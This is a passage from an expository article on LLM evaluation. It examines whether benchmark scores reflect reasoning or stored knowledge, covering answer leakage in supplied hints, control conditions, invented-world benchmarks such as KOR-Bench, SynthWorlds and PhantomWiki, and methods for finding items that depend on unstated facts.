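The roadmaps also leave out the last step, since it would reveal the final answer, and some omit another necessary step. A model may fail because it can't find a missing step, rather than because it can't combine the answers it has.

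Wang and colleagues re-examined 18 problems that they had labelled as real composition failures for one model. They gave a different model, Qwen3-8B, all the milestone answers and graded its work by hand. It solved 16 of the 18 at least once. They also found that five of the problems had faulty reference answers.

Failures of composition do occur, but it is uncertain how common they are. In one clear case, Qwen3-8B solved both milestones in all eight attempts, but failed the whole problem eight times after receiving both answers. With the same help, gpt-oss-20b solved the problem in six of eight attempts.

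The extra help also widened the gap between the two strongest models in the share of problems solved. Without help, gpt-oss-20b solved 45.5% of the problems at least once and DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 40.4%. Including problems solved at any level of help raised the figures to 60.5% and 51.7%. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the higher average accuracy per unaided attempt, 28.4% against 25.7%. An evaluator using only this average would rank it first and miss how many more problems gpt-oss-20b could solve with help.

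### When the added text gives away the solution

The main objection to supplying knowledge is that the added text can solve part of the problem. The milestone study does this intentionally, most obviously in its small test of ten programming problems. Models succeeded in 6.5% of attempts without help, 41.2% with a roadmap, and 88.8% with a roadmap and working helper functions. The helper functions are parts of a finished program, so the gain from adding them does not measure the effect of missing facts.

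Supplied text that helps give away the answer is harder to notice when it looks like general knowledge. One GPQA question that Li and colleagues print describes a gene therapy that makes cells skip a section of a faulty gene. The solver has to say which of four structures is not involved: the lariat, antisense, R-loops or the polyA tail. DeepSeek-R1's ingredients include the statements that R-loops "are not directly involved" in the cell's process for joining sections of genetic code and that adding a polyA tail is unrelated to skipping a section. Someone who knew no biology could use these two statements to narrow the choice to R-loops and the polyA tail.

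The ingredients from Qwen2.5-7B's own reasoning are even more direct. One states that using this kind of drug to skip a section "does not involve R-loops". Whether or not this is true, it answers the question. It passes for general knowledge because it doesn't mention the question or an option letter.

The own-ingredients control can't detect this kind of leak. Suppose a model concludes in its reasoning that R-loops are not involved, and the extraction step copies that conclusion into the list. When the model sees the list, it will probably give the same answer as before, so its score won't change. But a weaker model given a stronger model's conclusions may improve a great deal. The control is good evidence that the extraction step adds little of its own, but not that the ingredients contain only facts.

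Li and colleagues acknowledge that ingredients can narrow the search for a solution, and they describe their results as an upper bound on the effect of recall. This seems right, and it explains why the choice of extractor matters. If the gain came only from a fixed set of facts, two competent extractors working from the same reasoning should produce similar gains, but for Qwen on GPQA the gains were 13.0 and 8.5 points.

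Leakage is also a problem in BIRD, a benchmark of 12,751 questions about 95 databases, introduced in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023). To answer a question, the model writes a query in SQL, the standard database language. The query counts as correct if it returns the same result as the reference query. Many questions come with sentences of "evidence", which explain a formula, a technical term, a synonym or a code in the database. For example, one basketball database records a player who is a center as "pos = C".

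The evidence raises scores considerably. In *Companion Agents*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested three systems that use a language model to write queries, including RSL-SQL and CHESS. With the evidence, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 64.7% for RSL-SQL and from 47.8% to 62.1% for CHESS. Taken at face value, these gains would mean that missing knowledge caused at least a quarter of the errors made by each of the two systems.

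But the annotators who wrote the reference queries recorded the evidence as they used it, so it identifies the facts each query needs and sometimes expresses them in the same code. *DIVER* (Nan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the highest "eligible free rate" for students in Alameda County. The evidence defines the rate as the column "Free Meal Count (K-12)" divided by "Enrollment (K-12)". The reference query selects exactly this expression and sorts the results by nearly the same one. The researchers measured the overlap across BIRD's development questions and describe the leakage as severe.

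Some of the overlap is hard to avoid, because the question doesn't define the rate and someone has to specify which columns to divide. The evidence therefore supplies a missing specification more than a piece of knowledge, and a model that did badly without it might have no gap in its general knowledge.

Evidence helped people about as much as it helped the models. In the original 2023 results, human accuracy rose from 72.4% to 93.0% with evidence, while GPT-4's rose from 34.9% to 54.9%. Without evidence, people probably could not guess the author's definitions or the codes in an unfamiliar database. They probably did not lack common facts or SQL skill, since they scored 93% once they had the evidence.

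Yun and Lee (2025) point out in *SEED* that a solver could look up some of the evidence. The database, or the file that describes it, may show that "F" stands for female or give the normal range for a blood test. They built a system that inspects the database and writes evidence automatically. How much of the human help this can replace depends on the system using the evidence. CodeS-15B, a model for writing database queries, scored 44.4% without evidence, 55.4% with BIRD's evidence and 57.7% with the automatic version. For RSL-SQL, however, the automatic evidence recovered only about a third of the gain from BIRD's evidence.

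BIRD's evidence can also make a model's reasoning look worse than it is. Yun and Lee examined the 1,534 development questions and found that 148 had no evidence and 105 had faulty evidence. For a question about the full names of superheroes with blue eyes, for example, the evidence refers to the column of superhero names instead of the column of full names. Correcting the faulty evidence raised CodeS-15B's accuracy on those 105 questions from 44.8% to 54.3%. An evaluator who trusted the original evidence would have attributed that difference to the model's failure to use the knowledge supplied.

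### Controls

An evaluator can test some of these alternative explanations by changing the added text. The simplest control is to add irrelevant facts of about the same length, which shows whether prompt length alone affects the score. Wang and colleagues tried this and several other versions with a model they had trained from Qwen3-8B-Base. The table shows how many of the 354 problems the model solved at least once.

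| Added text | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Roadmap for a different problem | 78 |
| General advice to divide the problem into steps | 96 |
| Correct roadmap | 123 |
| Correct roadmap with wrong milestone answers | 119 |
| Correct roadmap with correct milestone answers | 140 |

The correct roadmap helped because it matched the problem, since general advice had no effect and a roadmap for another problem lowered the score. The model solved 27 more problems with the correct roadmap than with no added text, and 45 more than with the wrong roadmap, so using only the second comparison would exaggerate the benefit. This may have happened to some extent in the finance experiment, where Dou and colleagues added irrelevant text to the weaker conditions. Reporting both baselines is safer. Irrelevant text doesn't always lower scores, though. On 38 competition problems from AIME, a different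 model solved two without help and five with a roadmap for the wrong problem.

A list of facts taken from a solution usually follows the solution's order, which can guide the solver even if no single fact gives away the answer. To test this, Li and colleagues shuffled the ingredients into five random orders and averaged the scores. The large gains from DeepSeek-R1's ingredients remained, so order can't be the main explanation for them. However, shuffling doesn't remove conclusions such as the one about R-loops or change which facts are included.

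Another kind of shuffling swaps facts between questions. If the swap stays within one subject, each question gets text with the right vocabulary and style but the wrong content. The version with wrong milestone answers is similar because its answers came from other problems. It led to almost as many solved problems as the correct roadmap alone. Much of the benefit therefore came from the plan rather than the intermediate results.

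The most useful control for leakage may be to put the facts that an item needs in the prompt among many that it doesn't, so that the model has to work out which to use. Nan and colleagues did something close to this with a smaller version of CodeS. For each column that it retrieved from the database, they added up to 20 of the values stored there. Its score for choosing the right tables and columns fell from 85.5 to 78.2 out of 100. The score was 86.6 with short notes from the researchers' own system, which explores the database and reports only what seems relevant.

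The selection seems to matter a great deal, at least for CodeS. But the researchers also blame a limit on how much text part of the model could process, and irrelevant values that distracted it. A low score with unselected facts may therefore be due to trouble with long prompts instead of poor judgement about relevance. An evaluator could separate the two by adding the needed facts to lists of different lengths and checking how quickly accuracy falls as the lists get longer.

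No single version of the supplied text is neutral for every model. When Yun and Lee removed instructions about joining tables from their automatic evidence, CHESS's accuracy rose by 1.4 points and CodeS-15B's fell by 1.3. The effect of one supplied fact can also depend on the others. Nan and colleagues found that evidence about SQL functions and formulas raised accuracy only when the evidence about database values was correct, and lowered it otherwise.

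For the chlorate problem, a note on aluminium oxide would give away the metal. An evaluator could instead supply a table of ten common metals, listing each metal's atomic mass, its oxide and whether that oxide is amphoteric. The table would contain the same fact but still leave the solver to identify the metal.

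## Testing where prior knowledge cannot help

A table of ten common metals hides the useful fact in the chlorate problem, but a model that already knows about aluminium can ignore the table. An evaluator can prevent this by inventing a metal. Suppose an item states that veltrium weighs 30 g per mole, and that each unit of its oxide contains two veltrium atoms and three oxygen atoms. Carbon weighs 12 g per mole, and each carbon atom removes two oxygen atoms. The solver must find how much carbon is needed to turn the oxide made from 3 g of veltrium back into metal.

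The sample is 0.1 mol of veltrium, which makes 0.05 mol of oxide containing 0.15 mol of oxygen atoms. Removing them takes 0.075 mol of carbon, or 0.9 g. Veltrium doesn't exist, so no model can have learned its atomic mass or the formula of its oxide. Unlike the original problem, the text also specifies which gas forms.

The solver still has to know what a mole is and how to divide. Every written test requires some knowledge, if only to read the question. An invented item can remove only the particular facts that might give one model an advantage over another. Like other ways of supplying facts, it may also remove some of the reasoning.

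### KOR-Bench's invented rules

*KOR-BENCH* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of this kind with five categories. Each category has 25 rules, which people wrote or adapted to make them unlikely to appear in training text, and each rule has ten problems. The model sees the rule and one problem. The table gives the rules' average length and the accuracy of three models.

| Category | What the rule describes | Rule length, in characters | o1-preview | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
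|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | A new mathematical symbol | 51 | 88.8% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Logic | New logical rules or notation | 1,550 | 63.2% | 67.2% | 52.4% |
| Cipher | Steps for encrypting or decrypting text | 2,437 | 82.8% | 33.2% | 42.8% |
| Puzzle | A puzzle, number game or word game | 473 | 36.8% | 14.8% | 16.8% |
| Counterfactual | A fictional world | 4,573 | 92.8% | 91.2% | 92.0% |
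| All | | | 72.9% | 59.0% | 58.0% |

These models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do now. About four-fifths of o1-preview's lead over GPT-4o came from ciphers and puzzles, which take many steps. A difference in factual knowledge is unlikely to explain the cipher scores, because both models were given the full procedure.

A made-up rule in the style of the operation category might be:

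a ※ b = 2a + b²

Suppose a ※ b means 2a + b². Then 3 ※ 4 is 6 + 16, or 22. A harder problem is to find x if x ※ 5 = 31. Here 2x + 25 = 31, so x is 3. Ma and colleagues found that models were better at calculating a result directly than at finding an unknown. Both problems need ordinary algebra, but nobody could solve either without reading the rule.

### Knowledge orthogonality

Ma and colleagues call this property "knowledge orthogonality". *KORGym* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a later collection of games for testing models, defines it formally. In the definition, K is the background knowledge a model acquired in pre-training (apart from common sense), R is the rule, Q is the question and A is the answer. P(Q→A | R) is the strength of belief that A is a valid answer to Q, based only on the rule.

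A task is knowledge-orthogonal if it meets three main conditions:

1. The rule is complete in itself and doesn't depend on K.
2. Background knowledge may help or interfere, but it doesn't play a central part.
3. The rule matters far more than the knowledge: P(Q→A | R, K) ≈ P(Q→A | R) ≫ P(Q→A | K).

The knowledge impact factor, β, expresses how much the knowledge changes the result:

β = [P(Q→A | R, K) − P(Q→A | R)] / P(Q→A | R)

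If belief in the right answer is 0.80 from the rule alone and 0.82 with background knowledge, β is 0.025. If background knowledge lowers that belief to 0.60, β is −0.25. Under the definition, β can be at most a very small positive number but can fall almost to −1, so background knowledge can mislead a model badly but cannot help it much. A fourth condition in the definition only rearranges the formula for β.

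The conditions are not entirely consistent. If β were −0.9, belief with the knowledge would be a tenth of belief without it, which is hardly approximately equal. β is also hard to measure, because an evaluator can't remove what a model learned in pre-training. An evaluator can more easily check that knowledge alone isn't enough, by leaving out the rule. Ma and colleagues did this and report that models often struggled.

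Prior knowledge can probably help with some of the tasks meant to exclude it. KOR-Bench's counterfactual worlds come from 25 existing anime, television, film and game titles, so a model trained on material about a title may not need the description provided. Shi and colleagues include Sudoku, Minesweeper and 2048 among their games. Advice on playing these is plentiful online, and a model trained on more of it could have an advantage.

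### SynthWorlds and its two matching worlds

A score on invented rules doesn't show how much better the model would have done with familiar material. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SYNTHWORLDS*, measured this by building two sets of documents with the same structure, one about real people and places and the other about invented ones. They built them in four steps:

1. They took a connected network of about 161,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database. Each fact links two things, such as Ryan Reynolds and his birthplace, Vancouver.
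2. They used a language model to rename people, places and organisations. Ryan Reynolds became Derek Veylan and Vancouver became Metronis. George Vancouver, who gave the city its name, became Altheon Metronis, so the connection between the names survived. They also shifted all dates by 39 years, which kept the intervals the same.
3. A language model wrote a page about each thing under its invented name. Starting with the invented version made it harder for the model to slip in real facts that it remembered.
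4. They put the real names back to produce a matching set of real-world pages.

Each set has more than 6,000 pages. To check that the disguise worked, the researchers told a language model that each invented page described something real under a false name, and asked it to guess the real subject. They removed every page it identified. Two researchers also checked 798 of the source facts against 28 pages and found no contradictions.

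The renaming covers only named entities, such as people and places. General concepts like universities and substances like oxygen stay the same in the invented world. Knowing where someone was born therefore no longer helps a model, but knowing physics still does. For an item that depends on the atomic mass of aluminium, an evaluator would have to change the substance too.

Gu and colleagues set two tasks in both worlds. One has 1,200 pairs of questions that require combining two to four facts from different pages. For example, a solver has to name the person Ryan Reynolds's birthplace was named after, or the person Derek Veylan's birthplace was named after. The other has 1,000 pairs of navigation problems, in which a model must follow links from one page to another within 30 steps.

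They define the knowledge advantage gap, KA, as

KA = P_R − P_S

where P_R is performance in the real world and P_S is performance in the invented ("synthetic") one. For the questions, they calculated the gap under four conditions. The scores are F1, which here gives partial credit for words that match the reference answer.

| Condition | GPT-5-mini, real | GPT-5-mini, invented | GPT-5-mini gap | Gemini-2.0-Flash gap | gpt-oss-20b gap | gpt-oss-120b gap |
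|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 19.8 |
| One search before answering | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 20.1 | 20.8 | 21.5 |
| Searching and reasoning in turns | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 14.7 |
| All needed documents supplied | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 | −4.9 | −10.3 | −9.2 |

Without documents, the models could answer almost nothing about the invented world, as intended. A single search raised scores in both worlds, but the gap between them, measured in points, widened for all four models. In relative terms, GPT-5-mini's gap narrowed. Its score in the invented world rose from 1% of its real-world score to 49% with a single search, and to 70% when it alternated between searching and reasoning.

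The two gpt-oss models had smaller gaps in that third condition, but this may reflect lower scores in the familiar real world. Both scored lower there than they had with one search, apparently because they had trouble following the required format.

When the prompt contained all the needed documents and enough irrelevant ones to make ten, every model did better in the invented world. This suggests that the gap in the search conditions arose when documents were missing. The search system found 45% of the needed documents for GPT-5-mini in the invented world and 56% in the real one. A model answering about the real world could also make up for a missing document from memory.

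### Knowledge as a map

Even when models could read the full pages in the navigation task, they did better on real-world problems than on invented ones. When GPT-5-mini could see only the names of the links, it reached the target in 50.8% of the real-world problems and 19.8% of the invented ones, a gap of 31 points. With the full text of each page, it reached 52.3% and 30.6%, a gap of 21.7 points. Across the six models in this test, the gap with full text was between 9 and 22 points.

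The page text describes the current page, but a model also has to predict what the linked pages contain. In one problem, the target was the Brussels metropolitan area, and a model wrote that Ghent was in Belgium and would probably link to pages about Belgian geography. No page it had visited mentioned Belgium. When given only links, GPT-5-mini mentioned at least one name absent from the pages it had visited in 48% of its steps, and Gemini-2.0-Flash in 60%. Adding page text reduced these shares to 35% and 15%.

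This kind of knowledge can also explain a difference between models' scores. With page text, gpt-oss-120b trailed GPT-5-mini by 6.7 points in the real network but by only 0.3 in the invented one. Scores were lower in the invented network, which leaves less room for a gap, but the ratio of gpt-oss-120b's score to GPT-5-mini's also rose, from 0.87 to 0.99. GPT-5-mini's lead in the real network probably came more from prior knowledge than from better planning.

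### A new fictional world for each test

Future models may learn invented facts once they are published. *PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) therefore provides a program that creates a new world for each test. The program generates family trees, makes some pairs of people friends at random, and gives everyone a date of birth, a job and a hobby. It then writes a short article about each person from fixed templates.

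The program also writes the questions and works out their answers. One question might ask for the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching. The articles list only close relations, so the solver must find the birdwatcher, then the friend, then the friend's brother or sister, and finally that person's son. The program gets the last two steps from a rule:

nephew(X, Y) :- sibling(X, A), son(A, Y)

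Under this rule, Y is X's nephew if Y is the son of X's sibling. The solver doesn't see the rule, so the question still depends on unstated knowledge, though of a very common kind. The question may also be underspecified, because English speakers often count the son of a spouse's sibling as a nephew, and the rule excludes him.

In a world of 50 people, all the articles fit easily in the prompt. With worked examples of step-by-step reasoning in its prompt, GPT-4o scored 50.7 out of 100 in that world and 41.0 in a world of 500. The models were nearly perfect on the easiest questions and got worse as the number of steps grew, so unfamiliar names alone can't explain the low averages. These are again old models, and current ones would probably do much better.

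PhantomWiki has no real-world counterpart, so its scores cannot show how much a model would have gained from prior knowledge. Its articles are also repetitive because they are built from templates. Gong and colleagues tried having a language model write the articles but found factual errors, so they kept the templates. SynthWorlds has more natural text, but producing it took about 56,000 calls to language models and several rounds of checks. PhantomWiki can generate a world of 100,000 people and its questions in under six minutes on eight processor cores. A fresh world should prevent a model from memorising answers, although Gong and colleagues have not tested this.

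### Linguistics puzzles

Linguistics olympiad puzzles are also meant to supply everything the solver needs. A contestant might see sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, work out the grammar, and translate new sentences. Puzzle writers usually choose languages with little published material. But these languages are real, so a model's training data may include material about them.

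Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026), in *The IOL-AI Challenge*, tested models on problems from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad before they were published. The contest's jury scored Claude Opus 4.8 at 79.5, enough for a gold medal and fourth place among the human contestants. Leaked solutions can't explain this result, but knowledge of the languages might have helped.

The researchers tested nine models for such knowledge with four-option questions, where guessing would give 25%. The models got 73–94% right on facts about the five languages and 38–75% right on recognising their words. Models that knew more about the languages did not always score higher on the puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised 75% of the words and Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 52.5%, but when the puzzles were marked automatically, Claude scored 75.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.2.

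In another test, Sánchez and colleagues removed the languages' names and the background information about them. Scores fell for five of seven models and rose for two, but none of the changes was statistically significant. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large effect. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell by 5.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 16.2 to a rise of 3.9.

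The only language with a clear change was Yélî Dnye, spoken in Papua New Guinea, for which the average score fell from 21.0 to 15.2. The score probably fell because removing the language's name also removed a clue from the puzzle. "Dnye" means "language", and one item has "nkéli dnye" for "English language". The fall is therefore weak evidence that models had been using knowledge from their training.

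Even with the language's name removed, a model may recognise the words. *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore changes their spelling. As a simple illustration, the Swahili for "book" is "kitabu" and for "books" is "vitabu". If k becomes p, t becomes m, v becomes s and b becomes n throughout, the words become "pimanu" and "simanu". A solver can still see that the plural replaces the first letter, but knowing Swahili no longer helps. Puzzles about sounds need more care, because swapping the wrong letters could destroy the pattern. On average, models did better with the original spelling.

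### Changed numbers and missing facts

Some benchmarks keep a familiar problem and change its numbers. The diver in the earlier example falls 10 m and hits the water at 14.0 m/s. If the height becomes 15 m, the speed is 17.1 m/s, so a model that had memorised the first answer would get the second wrong. But the solver still needs to know the formula √(2gh), which the new version doesn't state.

*ABench-Physics* (2025) includes physics problems whose numbers can be changed, and reports that models' performance fell by 22.5% on average when they were. This is evidence that models relied partly on memorised solutions, unless the new numbers also made the calculations harder. Missing background knowledge would not explain the fall, because both versions of a problem require the same unstated facts. A model that had never learned the formula would probably fail both versions, so its score would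 hardly change.

An evaluator could vary the two separately. Changing the height tests whether the model can do more than repeat a memorized answer. Stating the formula tests whether the model failed because it didn't know or recall it. If the diver is on an imaginary planet with a stated value of g, the model doesn't have to remember that constant, but it still has to supply the formula.

### Whether invented text is harder in itself

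A model may do badly on invented material because the names are strange, the instructions are long or the format is awkward. Its score would then understate how well it reasons on ordinary problems.

Gu and colleagues used nearly identical sentences in both worlds, and models did slightly better with the invented names when all the documents were supplied. This is good evidence against a general penalty for invented names. The length of the rules also doesn't seem to explain the KOR-Bench scores, because the counterfactual category has the longest descriptions, at about 4,600 characters, and the highest scores.

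Ciphers are a more serious problem. Ma and colleagues took five cipher rules that caused many errors and broke the solutions into small steps. Models made few mistakes when encoding text or splitting it into parts, but failed nearly every time they had to rotate a grid, or fill or read one in an unusual order. These steps need reasoning in the broad sense, but they depend on keeping track of positions in a grid of text. A low cipher score could reflect trouble with this one operation and be a poor guide to how well a model reasons about chemistry or law.

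Comparing models with people can help find such problems. Sánchez and colleagues compared how often models and human contestants met each criterion in the olympiad's marking schemes, and found a moderate correlation of 0.57. Much of what was hard for people was also hard for models, although one problem was easier for models and another was easier for people.

### When learned knowledge gets in the way

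Prior knowledge can also lower a score, which corresponds to a negative β in the formal definition. In some of the SciCode failures described earlier, models replaced the stated equations with the textbook form. In KOR-Bench's counterfactual questions, the correct answer in a fictional world differs from the real-life answer. GPT-4o got 8% of these questions wrong and gave the real-life answer to 4.8%, which is 60% of its errors. For o1-preview, the share was 72%.

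*Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) introduced RoR-Bench to test whether models recite familiar solutions instead of reasoning. The benchmark takes simple, well-known problems and slightly changes a condition. For example, a river-crossing puzzle might be changed so that the boat can carry everything at once. Changing one phrase could reduce the performance of leading models of the time, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, by 60%.

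One could argue that errors on altered puzzles show failures of reading or attention, because the model might have reasoned well if it had noticed the change. But using the stated conditions is part of solving a problem. Both views are reasonable, but the score then measures resistance to habit as well as the ability to draw conclusions. A model that knows more might even do worse because the original puzzle is more familiar to it.

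Completely invented material should cause less interference because models have no familiar answer to fall back on. Gu and colleagues offer this as the reason models did better in the invented world when they had all the documents. Another possible reason is that some real-world questions had answers that were true but missing from the database. In either case, an evaluator who wants to exclude prior knowledge should prefer a wholly invented problem as a control over a slightly altered familiar one.

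### Whether the scores predict expert work

Expertise includes knowing which facts matter, so a model could do very well with ※ and veltrium and still be a poor chemist.

The evidence on this point is limited. Ma and colleagues report that KOR-Bench scores correlate with scores on other reasoning benchmarks, particularly MMLU-Pro, but they also list MMLU-Pro among the benchmarks that depend on knowledge. Larger and better-trained models tend to do well on both kinds of test, so the scores could correlate even if rule-following contributed little to the MMLU-Pro score.

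Defenders of invented tests can reply that the tests are meant to help explain a model's failures, not to predict expert performance. If a model does badly on real chemistry questions but well on invented chemistry of the same form, its developer has reason to look for missing knowledge, even if neither score predicts how well the model would do in a laboratory.

Invented tests could also be made more like real work. Gu and colleagues suggest renaming whole programming libraries and their functions, so that a model would have to write ordinary software from unfamiliar documentation. Researchers could give many models such a test, a separate test of the relevant facts and a set of new expert tasks. They could then check whether scores on the invented test improve predictions of scores on the expert tasks among models with about the same factual knowledge.

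## Finding which questions depend on unstated knowledge

Most evaluators use existing benchmarks, few of which list what a solver has to know for each item. An evaluator who wants to know how far a score depends on unstated knowledge must first find the items that need it. Researchers have tried labelling the questions, comparing a model's answers at different levels of effort, asking the model for the needed fact separately, and examining what happens inside the model.

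### Labelling the questions

In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted 12,609 questions from 11 biomedical test sets into "knowledge-heavy" and "reasoning-heavy" ones. They did this with a classifier based on PubMedBERT, a small language model for biomedical text. They trained it on most of the questions in MedXpertQA, a medical benchmark that already had expert labels of this kind, and kept back 100 questions, half of each type, for a final test.

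The classifier agreed with the expert labels on 81% of these questions, about as often as another medical expert did (79%). But a much simpler program that used only the number of words in the question agreed on 72%. Guessing would get 50%, so question length alone is enough to get 22 of the 31 points by which the classifier beats guessing.

Reasoning-heavy questions tend to be long because many of them describe a patient in detail. The classifier may have learned partly to recognise this format, so it may misjudge short questions that require a lot of reasoning. In a further test, its labels matched a medical expert's on 85 of 100 questions from outside MedXpertQA. This suggests that it also works on other benchmarks, though it could be relying partly on length there too.

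The classifier marked 32.8% of all the questions as reasoning-heavy, but the share varied enormously between benchmarks:

| Test set | Questions | Marked reasoning-heavy |
|---|---|---|
| MedBullets, four options | 308 | 97.7% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 68.3% |
| MedQA-USMLE | 1,273 | 65.4% |
| MMLU, health and biology | 1,535 | 11.7% |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 8.5% |
| PubMedQA | 1,000 | 4.2% |
| GPQA, medical | 390 | 3.8% |

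A third of the questions come from MedMCQA, so the overall figure would be much higher without that one benchmark.

A more basic limitation is that the labels describe how much reasoning a question takes, not what knowledge its text leaves out. One reasoning-heavy example describes a mechanic who becomes short of breath while repairing a tractor. He is sweating and wheezing, and his pupils are small. The solver has to choose a treatment. The signs fit poisoning by an organophosphate pesticide, for which the usual antidote is atropine, but the text mentions neither the pesticide nor the antidote. In a knowledge-heavy example, the solver has to identify the element that causes a livestock disease called blind staggers. Both questions depend on unstated knowledge, and most of the others in both groups probably do too.

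Comparing models' scores on the two groups is also risky. GPT-4o got 73.0% of the knowledge-heavy questions right and 58.5% of the reasoning-heavy ones, but much of this gap could come from one very hard benchmark, MedXpertQA, rather than from weaker reasoning. MedXpertQA supplies 40% of the reasoning-heavy questions and only 9% of the knowledge-heavy ones, and GPT-4o answered only 27.7% of MedXpertQA's knowledge-heavy questions correctly.

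Researchers also label the same benchmark differently. Wang and colleagues, who treat retrieval and reasoning as two ends of a continuum, class PubMedQA as mainly a reasoning benchmark, but the classifier marked 95.8% of its questions as knowledge-heavy. PubMedQA asks yes-or-no questions about the findings of medical studies. A solver can infer the answer from the study's abstract if it is provided, but otherwise must know the finding or guess. The right label therefore depends partly on what the evaluator puts in the prompt.

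The effect of step-by-step reasoning also differs between the two sets of labels. It raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 8.5 points on Thapa and colleagues' knowledge-heavy questions and by 4.7 points on their reasoning-heavy ones. Wang and colleagues found the opposite pattern across 16 models. Step-by-step prompting raised average scores on reasoning benchmarks for 14 of the models, but on knowledge benchmarks for only nine, with a typical change close to zero. The difference may be due to the large amount of mathematics in Wang and colleagues' reasoning group, since written working is especially useful for mathematics.

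### Comparing low and high effort

Another method uses models' performance instead of labels. Li and colleagues tested two OpenAI reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, on the 15,567 questions in SciReas, each at low and high "effort", a setting that controls how much a model can think before answering. They kept every question that at least one of the models got wrong at low effort and right at high effort. These 1,260 questions form a benchmark called SciReas-Pro.

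The idea is that a model has the same weights at both settings, so it has stored the same facts. If it succeeds only after more thinking, the question presumably needs more reasoning. Li and colleagues checked this in several ways:

- They compared the questions that o3-mini solved only at high effort with those that three other models solved only at high effort. Agreement was between 72% and 94%, depending on the benchmark and the model.
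- They showed GPT-4.1 pairs of questions, one from SciReas-Pro and one from the rest of SciReas, without saying which was which. It judged the SciReas-Pro question to need more reasoning in 71% of cases.
- They showed GPT-4.1 a model's wrong answer at low effort and a right answer at high effort, and asked why the first had failed. It blamed reasoning in 91% of cases. The researchers' own reading of 80 cases gave 90%.

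Each check has a weakness. The agreement figures probably include the many questions left out of both models' selections. If so, two random selections, each containing a tenth of the questions, would agree on 82% of all questions. The instructions for the paired comparison listed "deep domain knowledge application" as one sign of a reasoning-intensive question, so GPT-4.1 may sometimes have chosen the question that needed more knowledge. The instructions for the failure analysis described the wrong answer as coming from a "low-reasoning model", which may have made GPT-4.1 more likely to attribute the error to reasoning.

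Some questions probably entered SciReas-Pro by luck. A model that solves a question half the time at either setting has a one-in-four chance of failing at low effort and then succeeding at high effort. With two such models, there is a 44% chance that at least one does this. On SciEval, one of the ten benchmarks in SciReas, o3-mini's score fell by 0.4 points at high effort and o4-mini's rose by 0.4, yet the filter selected 21 SciEval questions. Li and colleagues don't describe running the models repeatedly at each setting, which would have removed many of the questions selected by luck.

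Extra thinking can also improve recall, as the WikiProfile results showed. The effect might be smaller here, since low effort already allows some thinking, but a question could still enter SciReas-Pro because the model remembered a formula only at high effort.

The type of question selected suggests that this isn't the main explanation. About 93% of the SciReas-Pro questions contain numbers, compared with the 64% that Li and colleagues reported for the larger set. More working helps with long calculations even when the model remembers every formula.

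The 88 questions without numbers may be different. Qwen's score on them nearly doubled after training on science, which suggests that it had lacked the relevant knowledge or failed to recall it. But the same training raised Llama's total only from 12 correct answers to 14, so the evidence is weak.

SciReas-Pro can't serve as a list of questions that need no outside knowledge. One of its 1,260 questions is the chlorate problem, whose text leaves out knowledge needed to solve it. The filter also discards questions that both models always fail, and they may fail some of these because they never stored the necessary fact.

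An evaluator could separate recall from reasoning by rerunning the selected questions at low effort with the needed facts in the prompt. If the model then succeeded, the extra thinking had probably helped it recall those facts, but if it still failed, it probably needed the extra thinking to reason.

### Asking for the fact separately

The most direct method is to ask the model for the needed fact in a separate conversation, then compare its accuracy on items where it gave the fact correctly with its accuracy on the others.

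Li and colleagues carried out part of this procedure when they turned knowledge ingredients into multiple-choice questions. One question is about the cause of hyperfine structure, a fine splitting of the lines in a kind of spectroscopy. The correct answer is interactions between unpaired electrons and the spins of atomic nuclei. They compared models' average scores on such questions, but didn't report whether a model that answered a particular question correctly was more likely to solve the item that question came from.

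An invented example shows how the full test would work. Suppose a benchmark has 200 items that each seem to need one unstated fact, and a model gets these results:

| | Items | Items solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model knows the fact | 140 | 112 | 80% |
| Model lacks the fact | 60 | 9 | 15% |
| All items | 200 | 121 | 60.5% |

In the formula introduced earlier, k is 0.70, r is 0.80 and g is 0.15, and the expected score is

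0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.605

If the facts made no difference, r and g should be about equal. Here they are 65 points apart, which suggests that most items depend on the facts.

The model fails 79 items and lacks the required fact for 51 of them. Missing knowledge does not explain all 51 failures, because if the model learned the facts and then solved 80% of the 60 items whose facts it had lacked, it would still fail 12. On that assumption, the missing facts account for 39 failures, and supplying them would raise the model's score to 80%.

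But the assumption may be false, because the items whose facts a model knows are often easier for other reasons too. This selection effect can make useless facts look important. Suppose half of the 200 items are easy and half are hard, and a model solves 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones whether or not it knows the relevant fact. If it knows the fact for 90 easy items and 50 hard ones, it will solve 96 of those 140 items, or 69%. It will solve 24 of the other 60, or 40%, which is 29 points lower.

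The evaluator can test for this by supplying the missing fact for each of the 60 items in the original example. If the model then solves 48 of them, the items are no harder than the rest. If it solves only 30, they are harder, and the missing facts account for 21 of its failures instead of 39. Supplying the facts is also useful for the 140 items where the model seemed to know them. An improvement there could mean that it knew a fact when asked but didn't think of it while solving the problem.

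Another control is to ask for a fact from the same subject that isn't needed to solve the item. For the chlorate problem, this could be the density of aluminium. If knowing the density predicts success on the problem as well as knowing the atomic mass does, both questions probably measure general familiarity with chemistry.

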